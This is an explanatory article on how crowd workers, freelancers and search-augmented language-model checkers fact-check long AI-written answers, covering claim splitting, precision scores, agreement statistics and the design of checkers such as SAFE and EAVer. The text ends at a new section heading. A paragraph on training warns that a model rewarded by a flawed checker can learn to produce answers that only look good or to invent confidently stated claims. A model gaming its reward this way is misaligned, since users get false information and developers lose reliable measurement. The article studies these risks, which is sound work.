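# Crowd workers and search-augmented language models as fact-checkers of long answers

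## What does it mean to fact-check a long answer?

Fact-checking a long answer means working out which of its many statements the evidence supports. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write biographies, explanations and research summaries, and their mistakes read as smoothly as everything else. People paid to judge statements, and programs in which a language model searches the web for evidence, do most of the checking. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for biographies, and the average answer had about 155 words and about 35 separate pieces of information. The reports that "deep research" systems write after searching the web may contain hundreds, according to Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) in *DeepFact*, and a specialist can spend hours checking one.

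### Splitting an answer into claims

The usual first step is to cut the answer into claims. A claim (many papers write "atomic fact") is a short statement that carries one piece of information and that a checker can judge alone. Suppose a chatbot produces this biography of an invented botanist:

> Elin Varga was a Hungarian-born botanist who worked in Uppsala. Her first book, a guide to alpine mosses, came out in 1931. In 1938 she won the Holm Medal, a Swedish prize for field botanists. She died in Uppsala in 1962.

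Four sentences yield ten claims. Suppose also that the checker has an encyclopaedia entry on Varga to compare them with.

| | Claim | What the entry contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elin Varga was born in Hungary. | The same | Supported |
| 2 | Elin Varga was a botanist. | The same | Supported |
| 3 | Elin Varga worked in Uppsala. | The same | Supported |
| 4 | Elin Varga's first book was a guide to alpine mosses. | The same | Supported |
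| 5 | Elin Varga's first book came out in 1931. | The year 1934 | Unsupported |
| 6 | Elin Varga won the Holm Medal in 1938. | No mention of a medal | Unsupported |
| 7 | The Holm Medal is a Swedish prize. | Not checked | Irrelevant |
| 8 | The Holm Medal is for field botanists. | Not checked | Irrelevant |
| 9 | Elin Varga died in Uppsala. | The same | Supported |
| 10 | Elin Varga died in 1962. | The same | Supported |

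The claims use her name instead of "she" or "her" because a checker who sees only claim 10 needs to know who died. The splitting instructions in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) require each claim to make sense to someone who has never seen the question.

"Supported" means that the evidence backs the claim. "Unsupported" means either that the evidence contradicts the claim (number 5) or that the checker found nothing on it (number 6). Claims 7 and 8 are irrelevant because they only matter if Varga won the medal. Min and colleagues also label claims irrelevant when the answer is not about the subject of the question. In one of their examples, the question was about a John Estes and the answer described the actor William Estes, so every claim in it was irrelevant, whether or not it was true.

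Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that are supported. Here it is 6 out of 10, or 60%. The total includes the two irrelevant claims; without them, the score would be 6 out of 8, or 75%. Min and colleagues, who turned this share into a widely used score for language models, also include irrelevant claims in the total. In their ChatGPT data, 50.0% of the labels were supported, 27.5% were unsupported and 8.3% were irrelevant. The remaining 14.2% were for questions that ChatGPT declined to answer. Leaving out these refusals gives 50.0 divided by 85.8, or 58.3%, which is the score they report.

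The score depends on how someone divides the text into claims, a problem that *DecMetrics* (2025) addresses. If claims 1 to 3 are merged into one claim and claims 9 and 10 into another, the same biography has three supported claims out of seven, or 43%. Published rules differ in this way. Min and colleagues split a sentence about a singer's appearances in three television programmes into a claim for each programme, and found one supported and two not. The rules in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation* keep a list with the same subject and verb together, so the whole sentence would be one unsupported claim. Opinions need a rule too. The instructions in *TriQua* (2026) treat a reported opinion as a fact about who holds it, so "critics described the movie as thrilling" becomes a checkable claim about the critics.

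The definition has two more limits. Every claim counts equally, so an invented medal lowers the score of Varga's biography no more than a wrong publication year does. Factual precision also doesn't count what an answer leaves out, so a model can raise its score by writing less. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. *Beyond Precision* (2026) therefore pairs precision with factual recall, the share of the relevant facts that an answer covers.

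### Why one verdict per answer is too coarse

Marking each answer true or false would take much less work, but Varga's biography would then get the same mark as one with ten wrong claims out of ten. Marking each sentence helps less than one might expect, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in the 2023 data from Min and colleagues mixed supported and unsupported information. A "partly supported" label doesn't solve this, since raters disagree about how much support counts as "partly".

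Huang and colleagues check whole sentences because programs that split sentences into smaller parts make mistakes of their own. They give each sentence the verdict of its worst part. This seems a reasonable trade-off for research reports, where a sentence's meaning can depend on the surrounding text.

A single verdict on a whole answer is even less useful when the answer is long. If each claim in a 35-claim answer independently has a 95% chance of being right, only about one answer in six will be free of errors. A model's claims can become much more accurate while its answers remain almost as likely to contain an error. This happened with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its answers were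 only 3% less likely to contain an error, because it made more claims per answer.

The two measures can even rank models differently. In OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, o3 had a slightly smaller share of wrong claims than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%) but a larger share of answers with at least one major error (22.0% against 20.6%). The gaps are small, and only the first measure includes minor errors, but neither model did better on both. By August 2026, OpenAI was reporting both the share of claims with an error and the share of answers with one, in *GPT-5.6* (2026).

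The choice of verdict labels also affects the measured error rate. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a study of the summaries that Google places above its search results, sorted 98,020 claims by how well they matched the pages that the summaries cited. About 11% failed in some way, but only 2,609, under 3%, directly contradicted a cited page. Either figure could be reported as the error rate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, let raters choose among "accurate", "inaccurate", "unsupported", "disputed" and "doesn't require attribution", then counted everything except "accurate" as inaccurate. That makes scoring simple, but it treats a sentence for which a rater found no evidence the same as a false one.

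### Who does the checking

The people who check claims differ a lot in what they know. Crowd workers are anonymous members of the public who do small paid tasks through an online platform. Jain and colleagues recruited theirs on Prolific and screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. Min and colleagues hired vetted freelancers, who had passed some test of that skill. Both kinds are paid raters, but results for one may not apply to the other.

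Professional fact-checkers work for news organisations or specialist groups, and mostly examine public statements and viral posts. A domain expert has research or professional training in the subject of the claim. Huang and colleagues required each expert to have published at least one peer-reviewed paper in the area as first author, a fairly demanding standard.

A search-based checker is a program that does the whole fact-check. Most follow the steps that *EAVer* (2026) describes, in which a language model splits the answer into claims, searches for evidence on each and decides whether the evidence supports it. SAFE (2024), a much-cited example, also rewrites vague references and filters claims for relevance, according to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026).

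### Agreement and accuracy

The simplest way to compare two checkers is the agreement rate, the share of claims on which they give the same verdict. This rate can be high by chance when one verdict is much more common than the other. For example, two raters might each mark 90 of the same 100 claims as supported and 10 as unsupported. If they both choose "supported" on 82 claims and "unsupported" on 2, they agree on 84%. But if each had assigned the same numbers of verdicts at random, they would have agreed on about 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

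Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For these raters, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, which is barely better than chance. If each rater instead marks 50 claims as supported and 50 as unsupported, and they again agree on 84, chance agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.68. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to more than two raters. Real data can be more extreme than this invented example. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, a medical study, eight raters reached 97% agreement on one item, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.027 because nearly all the ratings were the same. Researchers often read 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial". These cut-offs are arbitrary, as *Classification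 and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* acknowledges while using them.

Even a high kappa doesn't show that the raters are right. If the encyclopaedia's 1934 is a misprint, two careful raters who both consult it will wrongly reject claim 5. Programs can share errors too. *Fact-check?* (2026) had the search service Perplexity judge posts that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had already judged. Of the posts Grok had called true, Perplexity could resolve 177 and confirmed 149 (84%). According to the study, such rates overstate agreement with the truth wherever both models err in the same direction. In earlier work on a different sample, Renault and colleagues found that Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers only 57.9% of the time.

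To measure a checker's accuracy, researchers compare its verdict on each claim with a reference label, the verdict they treat as correct. The label may come from a majority vote or from more senior people. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test built on news reporting, expert evaluators agreed with one another only moderately (0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa), so a top tier of experts decided the labels. Reference labels contain mistakes, which can give a better checker a lower score than a worse one. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect checker scores 90%, while one that matches every label, including the wrong ones, scores 100%.

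One remedy is adjudication, a further examination of the claims on which two checkers differ. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for example, reports 75% agreement between people and the company's search-based grader, and someone would have to examine the other quarter to find out who was wrong. Adjudication still misses every claim that both checkers got wrong. Huang and colleagues also planted errors in the text, so they knew the right verdict on those errors before anyone started checking, though planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make unprompted.

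Accuracy on single claims also differs from accuracy on the total. If a checker wrongly rejects claim 4 and wrongly accepts claim 5, Varga's biography still scores 60%. Min and colleagues saw this with two automatic checkers on ChatGPT's biographies. One was better at picking out unsupported claims, with an F1 score of 80 against 71 (F1 penalises both missed errors and false alarms). But its estimate of factual precision was off by 6.8 points, because it mostly erred by marking unsupported claims as supported. The other checker's estimate was off by only 0.4 points because its mistakes roughly cancelled out, so it would work well for ranking models.

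### From measuring to training

A fact-checker's errors matter more when its verdicts train a model, even if they cancel out. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model over many rounds so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. Judgements can also be used more directly as the reward. When OpenAI trained GPT-5 to flatter users less, it scored answers for flattery and used the score as a reward signal. If a fact-checker's verdicts are used in either way, the model learns to produce whatever the checker tends to pass. Jain and colleagues warn that unreliable feedback risks rewarding answers that only look good. Suppose a checker seldom finds evidence about obscure people and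 so rejects true claims about them. Its scores would be somewhat too low, and training on its verdicts could teach a model to stop making such claims. Similarly, a checker that passes made-up claims stated confidently could teach a model to invent them.

When paid raters and search-based checkers disagree about a claim, which is usually right, and does a domain expert do better than either? How much does each kind of checking cost, and what does a model learn when its reward comes from one of them?

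## How does a search-based checker reach a verdict, and where does it go wrong?

It is easiest to understand a search-based checker by following one claim through it. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked a set of model-written biographies, including one of the Brazilian actor Jonathan Haagensen. According to the biography, Haagensen became known through *City of God*, a film that received four Academy Award nominations. The number is right, but SAFE marked the claim as unsupported. It got there in six steps:

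1. A language model split the text into claims. This one would have come out as something like "The film was nominated for four Academy Awards."
2. A second call to the model made the claim self-contained by replacing "the film" with the film's name.
3. A third call tested whether the claim was relevant to the question. A film's Oscar nominations are a borderline matter in an actor's biography, but the claim got through.
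4. The model wrote a query and sent it to Google, five times over.
5. SAFE kept the top three results for each query, and only their snippets (the few lines of text that Google shows under each link).
6. A last call compared the claim with the snippets and gave a verdict.

According to *EAVer*, steps 2 to 6 can take 13 calls per claim: one to rewrite the claim, one to test its relevance, five to write queries, five to run searches and one to reach a verdict.

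The error began at step 5. The queries returned nearly the same results each time, and one misleading fragment kept recurring: "75 wins & 50 nominations. Academy Awards, USA." The model took 50 for the number of Oscar nominations, but it is the film's total across all awards bodies. Zhao and colleagues' own checker ran one search, read the page titles as well as the snippets, and got the claim right.

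### Four versions of the pipeline

Other checkers merge, drop or rearrange these steps.

| Checker | What it takes from the answer | Evidence | Searches per claim | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's estimator (2023) | Every piece of information | Passages from the subject's Wikipedia page | No web search | Supported, not supported |
| SAFE (2024) | Every piece of information, rewritten and then filtered for relevance | Google snippets | Up to five | Supported, unsupported |
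| VeriScore (2024) | Only claims that evidence could settle | Titles, snippets and links from Google | One | Supported, contradicted, inconclusive |
| OpenAI's grader (2025) | Claims relevant to the question | Whatever the model finds with a browser | Up to three | True, false, unsure |

FActScore's estimator, the automatic part of the work by Min and colleagues, is the oldest and simplest of these checkers. It only had to check biographies, so it split the subject's English Wikipedia page into passages of up to 256 tokens (roughly 200 words) and picked the five closest to the claim. It gave a language model the passages, the claim and the words "True or False?", then compared the probabilities of the two answers. Min and colleagues also tried turning each claim into a question, which worked worse. For the claim that Samuel Oboh is an architect, the program generated a question about his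 job and got the answer "Vice President". That answer is also correct, but the program rejected the claim because the two answers differed.

One variant added a second test, in which another model hid each word of the claim in turn and estimated how likely that word was, given the text on Wikipedia. The claim passed only if both tests accepted it. This helped catch claims that merely sounded right. The first test accepted "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian", apparently because of the name, while the second rejected it because a passage calls him a Canadian architect.

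Much of what a chatbot writes can't be checked, so VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracted only "verifiable claims", each of which describes a single event or state with the details of time and place needed to identify it. It skipped advice, opinions and fiction. The model read one sentence at a time, along with the question, up to three sentences before it and one after, so it could fill in names without SAFE's separate rewriting step. Each claim then served as its own search query, and the model judged it against up to ten results.

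When OpenAI tested GPT-5 on public question sets in August 2025, it gave most of the fact-checking to o3, the model that GPT-5's reasoning version replaced. In one call, o3 listed the relevant claims in an answer as self-contained sentences without repeats, which covers SAFE's first three steps. Another instance of o3 with a browser then checked the claims in batches of ten, with the question and the full answer as context. It could use one source for several claims and had to attach links and extracts to its verdicts.

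Under the instructions, the grader shouldn't count an error if the evidence contradicts the listed claim but not the original answer. This sensible rule means the model isn't automatically penalized when the first step rewrites a claim badly. One weakness is that o3 was also among the models tested, so it graded some of its own answers. A model that makes a mistake when writing may make it again when checking.

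### Claims that shouldn't have been on the list

Song and colleagues found many problems in the lists of claims that SAFE extracts from text. Some claims were trivial ("3.2 is a number") or too vague to check ("All My Sons has key themes"). Others overlapped. From a text about Longwood House, Napoleon's residence on Saint Helena, SAFE produced four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the house weren't a museum, that one mistake would count as three errors. A correct sentence would count as four supported claims, though a reader would see only one or two pieces of information in it.

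Unresolved pronouns cause a different kind of error. From a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, FActScore extracted "His notable film credits include The Game." This is usually harmless if the program checks only Flaherty's Wikipedia page, but on the open web "his" could refer to anyone in the cast. Checking only that page doesn't help with another claim that Zhao and colleagues cite from a Flaherty biography, "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", because the film isn't named. Even full names can be ambiguous. Three human raters gave three different verdicts on whether Jessica Barboza was born in São Paulo, probably because their search results covered several people with that name.

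SAFE's relevance test was meant to remove irrelevant claims, but it also removed relevant ones. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE's first three steps on five texts, the test removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. One question asked about the interiors of beautifully decorated castles and requested especially beautiful examples. The answer named Castello Maniace in Siracusa, and the test removed the claim that the castle was built from 1232 to 1239. Most of the other removed claims were worthless, such as "Castello Maniace is Castello Maniace", but a better splitter wouldn't have produced them.

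Five texts are a small sample, and the value of a relevance test depends on the model being checked. Zhao and colleagues left the test out of their checker because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in current models' answers. In 2023, however, Min and colleagues found irrelevant material in about a quarter of Perplexity's biographies, often because Perplexity had copied search results wholesale. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, filtering for relevance lowered the factual precision of methods that produce long answers by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a set of more general questions.

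Song and colleagues hired three experienced annotators on the freelance platform Upwork to compare VeriScore's lists with SAFE's. The annotators saw 120 texts, each with both lists, in random order. They chose VeriScore's list in 334 of 360 comparisons (93%) and hesitated over 19 of the 26 in which they chose SAFE's. All three made the same choice on 99 texts.

This comparison somewhat favoured VeriScore. To save time and money, Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance test, which might have removed some of its poor claims. They also asked which list had the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what they had designed VeriScore to produce. The texts included Reddit anecdotes and short stories, where a checker that extracts everything looks bad. But VeriScore also won clearly on biographies, which SAFE's splitting instructions were written for, so the 93% probably overstates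 a real advantage.

The problem persists despite better instructions and newer models. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, two researchers independently labelled the same 300 claims from an automatic pipeline, and both judged that 24 weren't actually claims.

Some sentences can't be split without losing part of their meaning. One of Song and colleagues' examples is the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A checker could confirm the victory and the reputation separately without confirming that the victory strengthened the reputation. If it checks the sentence whole, it probably won't find a page that makes the connection, and it will label the claim inconclusive.

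### When the search finds nothing

A search-based checker can reject even a well-formed claim because of what the search returns. SAFE rejected the claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla has appeared in numerous plays. His Wikipedia page has several paragraphs on his stage career, which began in 1964, but the search snippets contained only his date of birth, a few film and television titles, and notes from Google such as "Missing: career plays". Zhao and colleagues think these notes may have misled the model.

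To see how often search results settle a claim, Song and colleagues had annotators check 320 claims that GPT-4 had extracted from model answers. The annotators labeled each claim supported, contradicted or inconclusive based on its Google results.

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive | 135 | 42.2% |

The three annotators mostly agreed on the 50 claims they all judged, giving the same verdict on 41 of them (82%), with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.73. Each of the other 270 claims had only one annotator, so these figures describe a fairly small part of the data. But the inconclusive verdicts don't seem to come from careless reading, since 15 of the 41 unanimous verdicts were inconclusive.

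Because contradictions were rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive claims under a single "unsupported" label. The evidence contradicted only 9 of the 144 claims with this label. For the other 135, Google's snippets were inconclusive.

Song and colleagues looked more closely at 15 of the inconclusive claims. Two were too vague for anyone to check. Reading the full web page confirmed one, about the Angular software framework, because a notice at the bottom names Google as the framework's maintainer. Further searches on the other twelve found weak evidence against one claim, about batteries, and nothing decisive on the remaining eleven. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that short snippets are only part of the problem.

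Many of the claims that stay unresolved combine facts that no single page contains. One such claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search result mentioned both stuffed tigers and the period, and an extensive search by hand found no evidence for or against the claim. Huang and colleagues expect this to be a bigger obstacle in research reports, where checking a statement can require reading and comparing whole papers.

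A search that finds no evidence can also lead a checker to accept a claim it should reject. Min and colleagues looked at 30 wrong verdicts from a version of their estimator that used ChatGPT as the judge. In 70% of them, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim. To show that an actor did not appear in a film, for example, a checker usually has to read the whole page and notice that the film is missing, and five passages aren't enough for that. ChatGPT's usual mistake was to accept such claims. Without evidence, the verdict seems to depend mostly on the model's tendency to accept or reject claims.

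A separate verdict for missing evidence helps if the model uses it properly. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks encyclopaedia articles written by a language model, requires its judge to answer "insufficient" when the evidence doesn't mention something. The judge can answer "refuted" only when the evidence contains a statement that is incompatible with the claim. The prompt includes three worked examples because, without the rule, a judge tends to treat missing evidence as contradiction, which inflates the share of claims judged false.

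### How a good average hides bad verdicts

At its best, the estimator by Min and colleagues came within 2 points of the human score. That is an error in the average, where opposite mistakes cancel out, and the share of wrong verdicts can be much larger:

error in the average = (false passes − wrong rejections) / number of claims

share of wrong verdicts = (false passes + wrong rejections) / number of claims

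A false pass is an unsupported claim that the checker accepts, and a wrong rejection is a supported claim that it rejects. Both can be roughly estimated from the published figures for ChatGPT's biographies. Human raters rejected about 42 of every 100 claims. The variant with two tests, which used a small version of Meta's LLaMA model as its judge, rejected about 41. Its F1 score of 70.5 on unsupported claims implies that the raters had also rejected only about 29 of those 41. The same calculation works for the ChatGPT-based version and, for comparison, a coin flip.

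| Out of 100 claims | False passes | Wrong rejections | Wrong verdicts | Error in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA with both tests | 12 | 12 | 24 | 0.4 points |
| ChatGPT with retrieved passages | 11 | 4 | 15 | 6.8 points |
| Coin flip | 21 | 29 | 50 | 8.3 points |

The checker whose average nearly matched the human average got about a quarter of its verdicts wrong. A coin flip, which is useless for judging any single claim, came almost as close to the human average as the ChatGPT-based checker did.

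The figure of under 2 points also depends on choosing the best variant for each model that wrote the biographies. LLaMA with both tests was off by 9.9 points on Perplexity's biographies. LLaMA with retrieved passages alone was off by just 0.1 on those, but by 17.1 on ChatGPT's. It isn't possible to know in advance which variant will suit a new model, and Min and colleagues recommend running two and comparing them. The choice seems to matter less for ranking models. The scores from their two best variants had a correlation of 0.99 across twelve models and a set of human-written biographies.

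Accuracy is similarly misleading when most claims are true. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a stripped-down version of their checker on sentences from 380 model answers. It judged 79% of the sentences correctly but caught only 16% of the unsupported ones. Judging from their figures, about 80% of the sentences were supported, so a program that accepted every sentence would have scored slightly higher.

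For most purposes, it is more useful to know how many unsupported claims a checker passes. *EAVer* compares checkers on 6,954 claims with human labels, running all the older checkers on GPT-4.1. SAFE passed 66% of the unsupported claims, VeriScore 50% and FActScore 47%. Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer model, passed 42% without searching. These shares cover only the claims that a program could match to the human list by wording, and FActScore's lists matched it poorly, so small differences between the checkers don't mean much. But SAFE clearly did badly, and its error here was to accept too many claims, the opposite of its error on Gasalla and *City of God*.

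### The checkers of 2026

Most of the older checkers treat each claim separately, which wastes searches when several claims concern the same person. *EAVer* reports that these checkers run between 36 and 104 searches per answer, and that roughly a quarter to two-thirds of the links are repeated. The paper introduces a checker, also called EAVer, that uses a single model to handle the whole answer. It groups claims about the same person or event and rates its own confidence in each claim. If it is highly confident about a whole group, it judges the group from memory. Otherwise it runs one search for the group and summarizes the results in a short note, which it can reuse for later claims.

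The team trained EAVer on 1,447 demonstrations that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote with access to the correct verdicts. The best version is built on a fairly small open model and needs about three searches per answer. On the human-labelled test, it wrongly accepted 36% of the unsupported claims, which is better than the older checkers but still a high error rate.

EAVer's confidence ratings are an unreliable guide to its accuracy. It judged 85% of high-confidence claims correctly, 67% of medium-confidence claims and 80% of low-confidence claims. Low-confidence claims often contain rare names, which make searches precise. Medium-confidence claims tend to sound familiar, such as "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922". He received the 1921 prize in 1922, and a search brings up pages with both years.

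Wang and colleagues' checker, ElementCheck, doesn't begin by splitting sentences. It maps which people, places and things a sentence connects, and checks simple sentences whole. In complicated ones it judges each connection, rewrites the unclear parts as new claims and searches again for those alone. This second look turned out to matter much more than the amount of evidence. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, they tried several changes to the stripped-down version that caught 16% of unsupported sentences:

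| Change | Unsupported sentences caught |
|---|---|
| None (10 search results) | 16% |
| 20 search results | 11% |
| Extracts from full web pages | 9% |
| 10 search results and a second look at unclear parts | 52% |

The full-page result is surprising because reading the whole Wikipedia page would have settled the claim in the Gasalla case. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes FaStFact, a 2025 checker that relies on full pages for every claim it can't label with near-certainty from memory. The most likely explanation is that a full page helps when it is the right page, and otherwise adds irrelevant text that distracts the model.

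When the stronger GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-4o-mini, the complete ElementCheck caught 80% of unsupported sentences, up from 56%, but it also rejected a third of the supported ones, up from 13%.

Other designs from this year concentrate on the verdict. *OpenFC* (2026) instructs the model to search before judging and offers four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information and conflicting evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) adds rules that an ordinary program applies after the model answers. A verdict of supported or refuted stands only if the model rated at least one passage as pointing the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. A verdict of supported also requires the evidence to cover everything the claim asserts. If passages point in opposite directions, the verdict becomes conflicting evidence. If the claim contains a word such as "said" or "announced", a second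 model call checks whether the sources establish who made the statement and when.

*Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) instead gives its agent written guidance modelled on the skills of human fact-checkers. The guidance includes a four-tier ranking of sources, advice on when to stop searching and a requirement to look for evidence against the claim before reaching a verdict.

Stricter rules of this kind should reduce unjustified verdicts, but they will also leave more claims marked as lacking enough information. Excluding the inconclusive claims among VeriScore's 320 would raise factual precision from 55% to 95%.

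## How do paid raters check claims, and how consistent are they?

Researchers usually score a search-based checker against people's verdicts, so the score depends partly on how those people worked. The labels that Min and colleagues collected in 2023 matter more than most because Google DeepMind used them as the human verdicts in its test of SAFE, the best-known comparison between raters and a program. VentureBeat covered the test in *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*.

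### How the best-known labels came about

Min and colleagues chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread evenly across nationalities and levels of fame, so many of them were obscure. They asked InstructGPT (a forerunner of ChatGPT), ChatGPT and Perplexity for a biography of each person. The systems refused some requests, which left roughly 500 biographies.

InstructGPT split the biographies into claims. Freelancers from Upwork then corrected its lists, splitting 18% of the claims further and merging 34%. A second group of freelancers, who had all listed fact-checking as a skill, judged the claims. All the freelancers had passed a two-hour test, and they earned 15 to 25 dollars an hour.

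Each task covered the three biographies of one person, about 100 claims in total. The rater went through them sentence by sentence, in four steps:

1. Decide whether each claim is relevant to the person.
2. Look for evidence in English Wikipedia, including pages other than the person's own.
3. Click on the sentence that supports the claim, or mark the claim as unsupported.
4. Rewrite the biography's sentence if any claim in it is wrong.

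Raters had to ignore their own knowledge and every other source, so they rejected any claim that Wikipedia didn't cover, true or not.

The instructions also included rules for borderline cases. Elizabeth Taylor and Richard Burton did divorce, but raters had to mark that claim as unsupported if the biography never mentioned that they remarried. If a biography said that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry while she was at the Sorbonne, raters could accept "Marie Curie was at the Sorbonne" only if she was there when she won. A program that judges each claim alone would probably accept the divorce claim, and would accept the Sorbonne claim if Curie was ever there. Some of the gap between raters and programs therefore comes from the rules they follow rather than their skill.

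### Where two raters disagreed

Min and colleagues assigned one rater to most tasks and two raters to 10% of them. Where there were two, they gave the same verdict on 96% of InstructGPT's claims, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of Perplexity's.

Rater mistakes caused 21% of the disagreements. Since the two raters disagreed on roughly 9% of claims, these mistakes affected only about 2% of the claims with two labels. Most of the other disagreements were about judgement. For example, Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer is titled "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)", but the metal detector he is known for existed decades before his patent, so one rater might accept that he was an inventor and another might not. In other cases, Wikipedia contradicted itself or the raters were thinking of different people with similar names.

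Min and colleagues also re-examined 30 claims from Perplexity's biographies that raters had marked as unsupported. Twenty were Perplexity's errors, since Wikipedia either contradicted the claims or would be expected to mention them if they were true. Five were matters of opinion, one was irrelevant and one came from a passage where Wikipedia was wrong. The other three were mistakes by the raters. In one of these, a rater rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for *Românul*, probably after reading only Arbore's own page, which doesn't mention it. The page on *Românul* lists him among its staff.

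Three mistakes in 30 is 10%, but with such a small sample the true share could plausibly be from 2% to 27%. The check also left out claims that raters had accepted, so it couldn't find errors they had let through.

### Were they crowd workers?

Unlike most crowd workers, the raters in the SAFE comparison had claimed a relevant skill and passed a long test, but they did not need any special knowledge of the people in the biographies. Neither VentureBeat's term for them, "crowdsourced workers", nor Min and colleagues' term, "experts", fits well. VentureBeat also quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who suggested that "superhuman" might only mean better than "an underpaid crowd worker".

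The difference matters because anonymous crowd workers can produce very poor results. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), researchers spent almost £800 on crowd workers' ratings of summaries. They screened the workers, ran several pilots and offered a bonus for passing a deliberately simple attention check, but only 24% passed it. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which studied text classification rather than fact-checking, crowd workers agreed with other human labellers less often than language models did.

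Beating the freelancers is therefore a better result for a program than beating "the crowd", and Marcus undersells it a little, though he is right that it isn't the same as beating professional fact-checkers. The freelancers were competent, but they worked in a hurry and could use only one source. Min and colleagues put the cost at 4 dollars per biography, which buys 10 to 16 minutes at the freelancers' hourly rates. That is about 17 to 28 seconds per claim for searching, clicking and rewriting. The same people might do much better with the whole web and an hour per biography.

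VentureBeat also called for more openness about the raters' background, pay and working methods. Much of this was already public in the 2023 paper, which, unusually, printed the full instructions. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. They found recruitment details for 90% of the tasks, but released guidelines for only 34% and information on training for 19%. Papers that used people to evaluate models gave less detail than papers that used them to build datasets. The figures for the whole field may be lower, because the search terms favoured papers that emphasise human labelling.

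### Nine to fourteen seconds per claim

In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) studied biographies that mix up people with the same name. In one, a Llama model described a Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to a man in American football, so each claim is true of one Dick Hanley but the biography matches neither. They proposed a stricter score, D-FActScore, which checks all the claims that seem to be about one person against a single Wikipedia page.

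Three Upwork freelancers with fact-checking experience labeled 300 biographies. A rater first read the text without looking anything up and decided how many people it seemed to describe. The rater then matched each person to a Wikipedia page and checked every claim about that person against it. If the page didn't support a claim, the rater also looked for a page about someone else with the same name that the claim might have come from.

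The average biography had 21 claims and took raters three to five minutes to check, or about 9 to 14 seconds per claim. At a typical reading speed of four words a second, that is enough time to read 35 to 55 words, less whatever time the biography itself takes. A rater can find a date in an open page in that time, and one sentence of evidence may settle several claims. But nobody can read a long page in 14 seconds to confirm that it doesn't mention something. Raters then have to guess, either by rejecting whatever they can't find quickly or by accepting whatever sounds right.

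Two raters labelled 10% of the biographies and agreed on 74% to 85% of the claims, depending on the model. Because most of the claims were supported, much of this agreement could be due to chance. The table gives estimates of Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published share of each verdict.

| Biographies written by | Study | Agreement rate | Expected by chance | Kappa (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
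| InstructGPT | Min and colleagues | 96% | 39% | 0.93 |
| ChatGPT | Min and colleagues | 90% | 45% | 0.82 |
| Perplexity | Min and colleagues | 88% | 55% | 0.73 |
| Tulu, given Wikipedia passages | Chiang and Lee | 85% | 72% | 0.47 |
| Llama, given Wikipedia passages | Chiang and Lee | 74% | 66% | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, given Wikipedia passages | Chiang and Lee | 84% | 85% | −0.09 |

On ChatGPT's biographies, the raters hired by Chiang and Lee agreed 84% of the time, which is no more often than chance would predict. These estimates are rough because each of the last three rows depends on only ten biographies, whose mix of verdicts may differ from that of the full set, and because the calculation treats unsupported and irrelevant claims as one group. Still, the gap between the two studies is large. Lack of time is one likely reason, and another is that deciding which Dick Hanley a sentence describes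 is harder than looking up a known person.

### When raters can say that they are unsure

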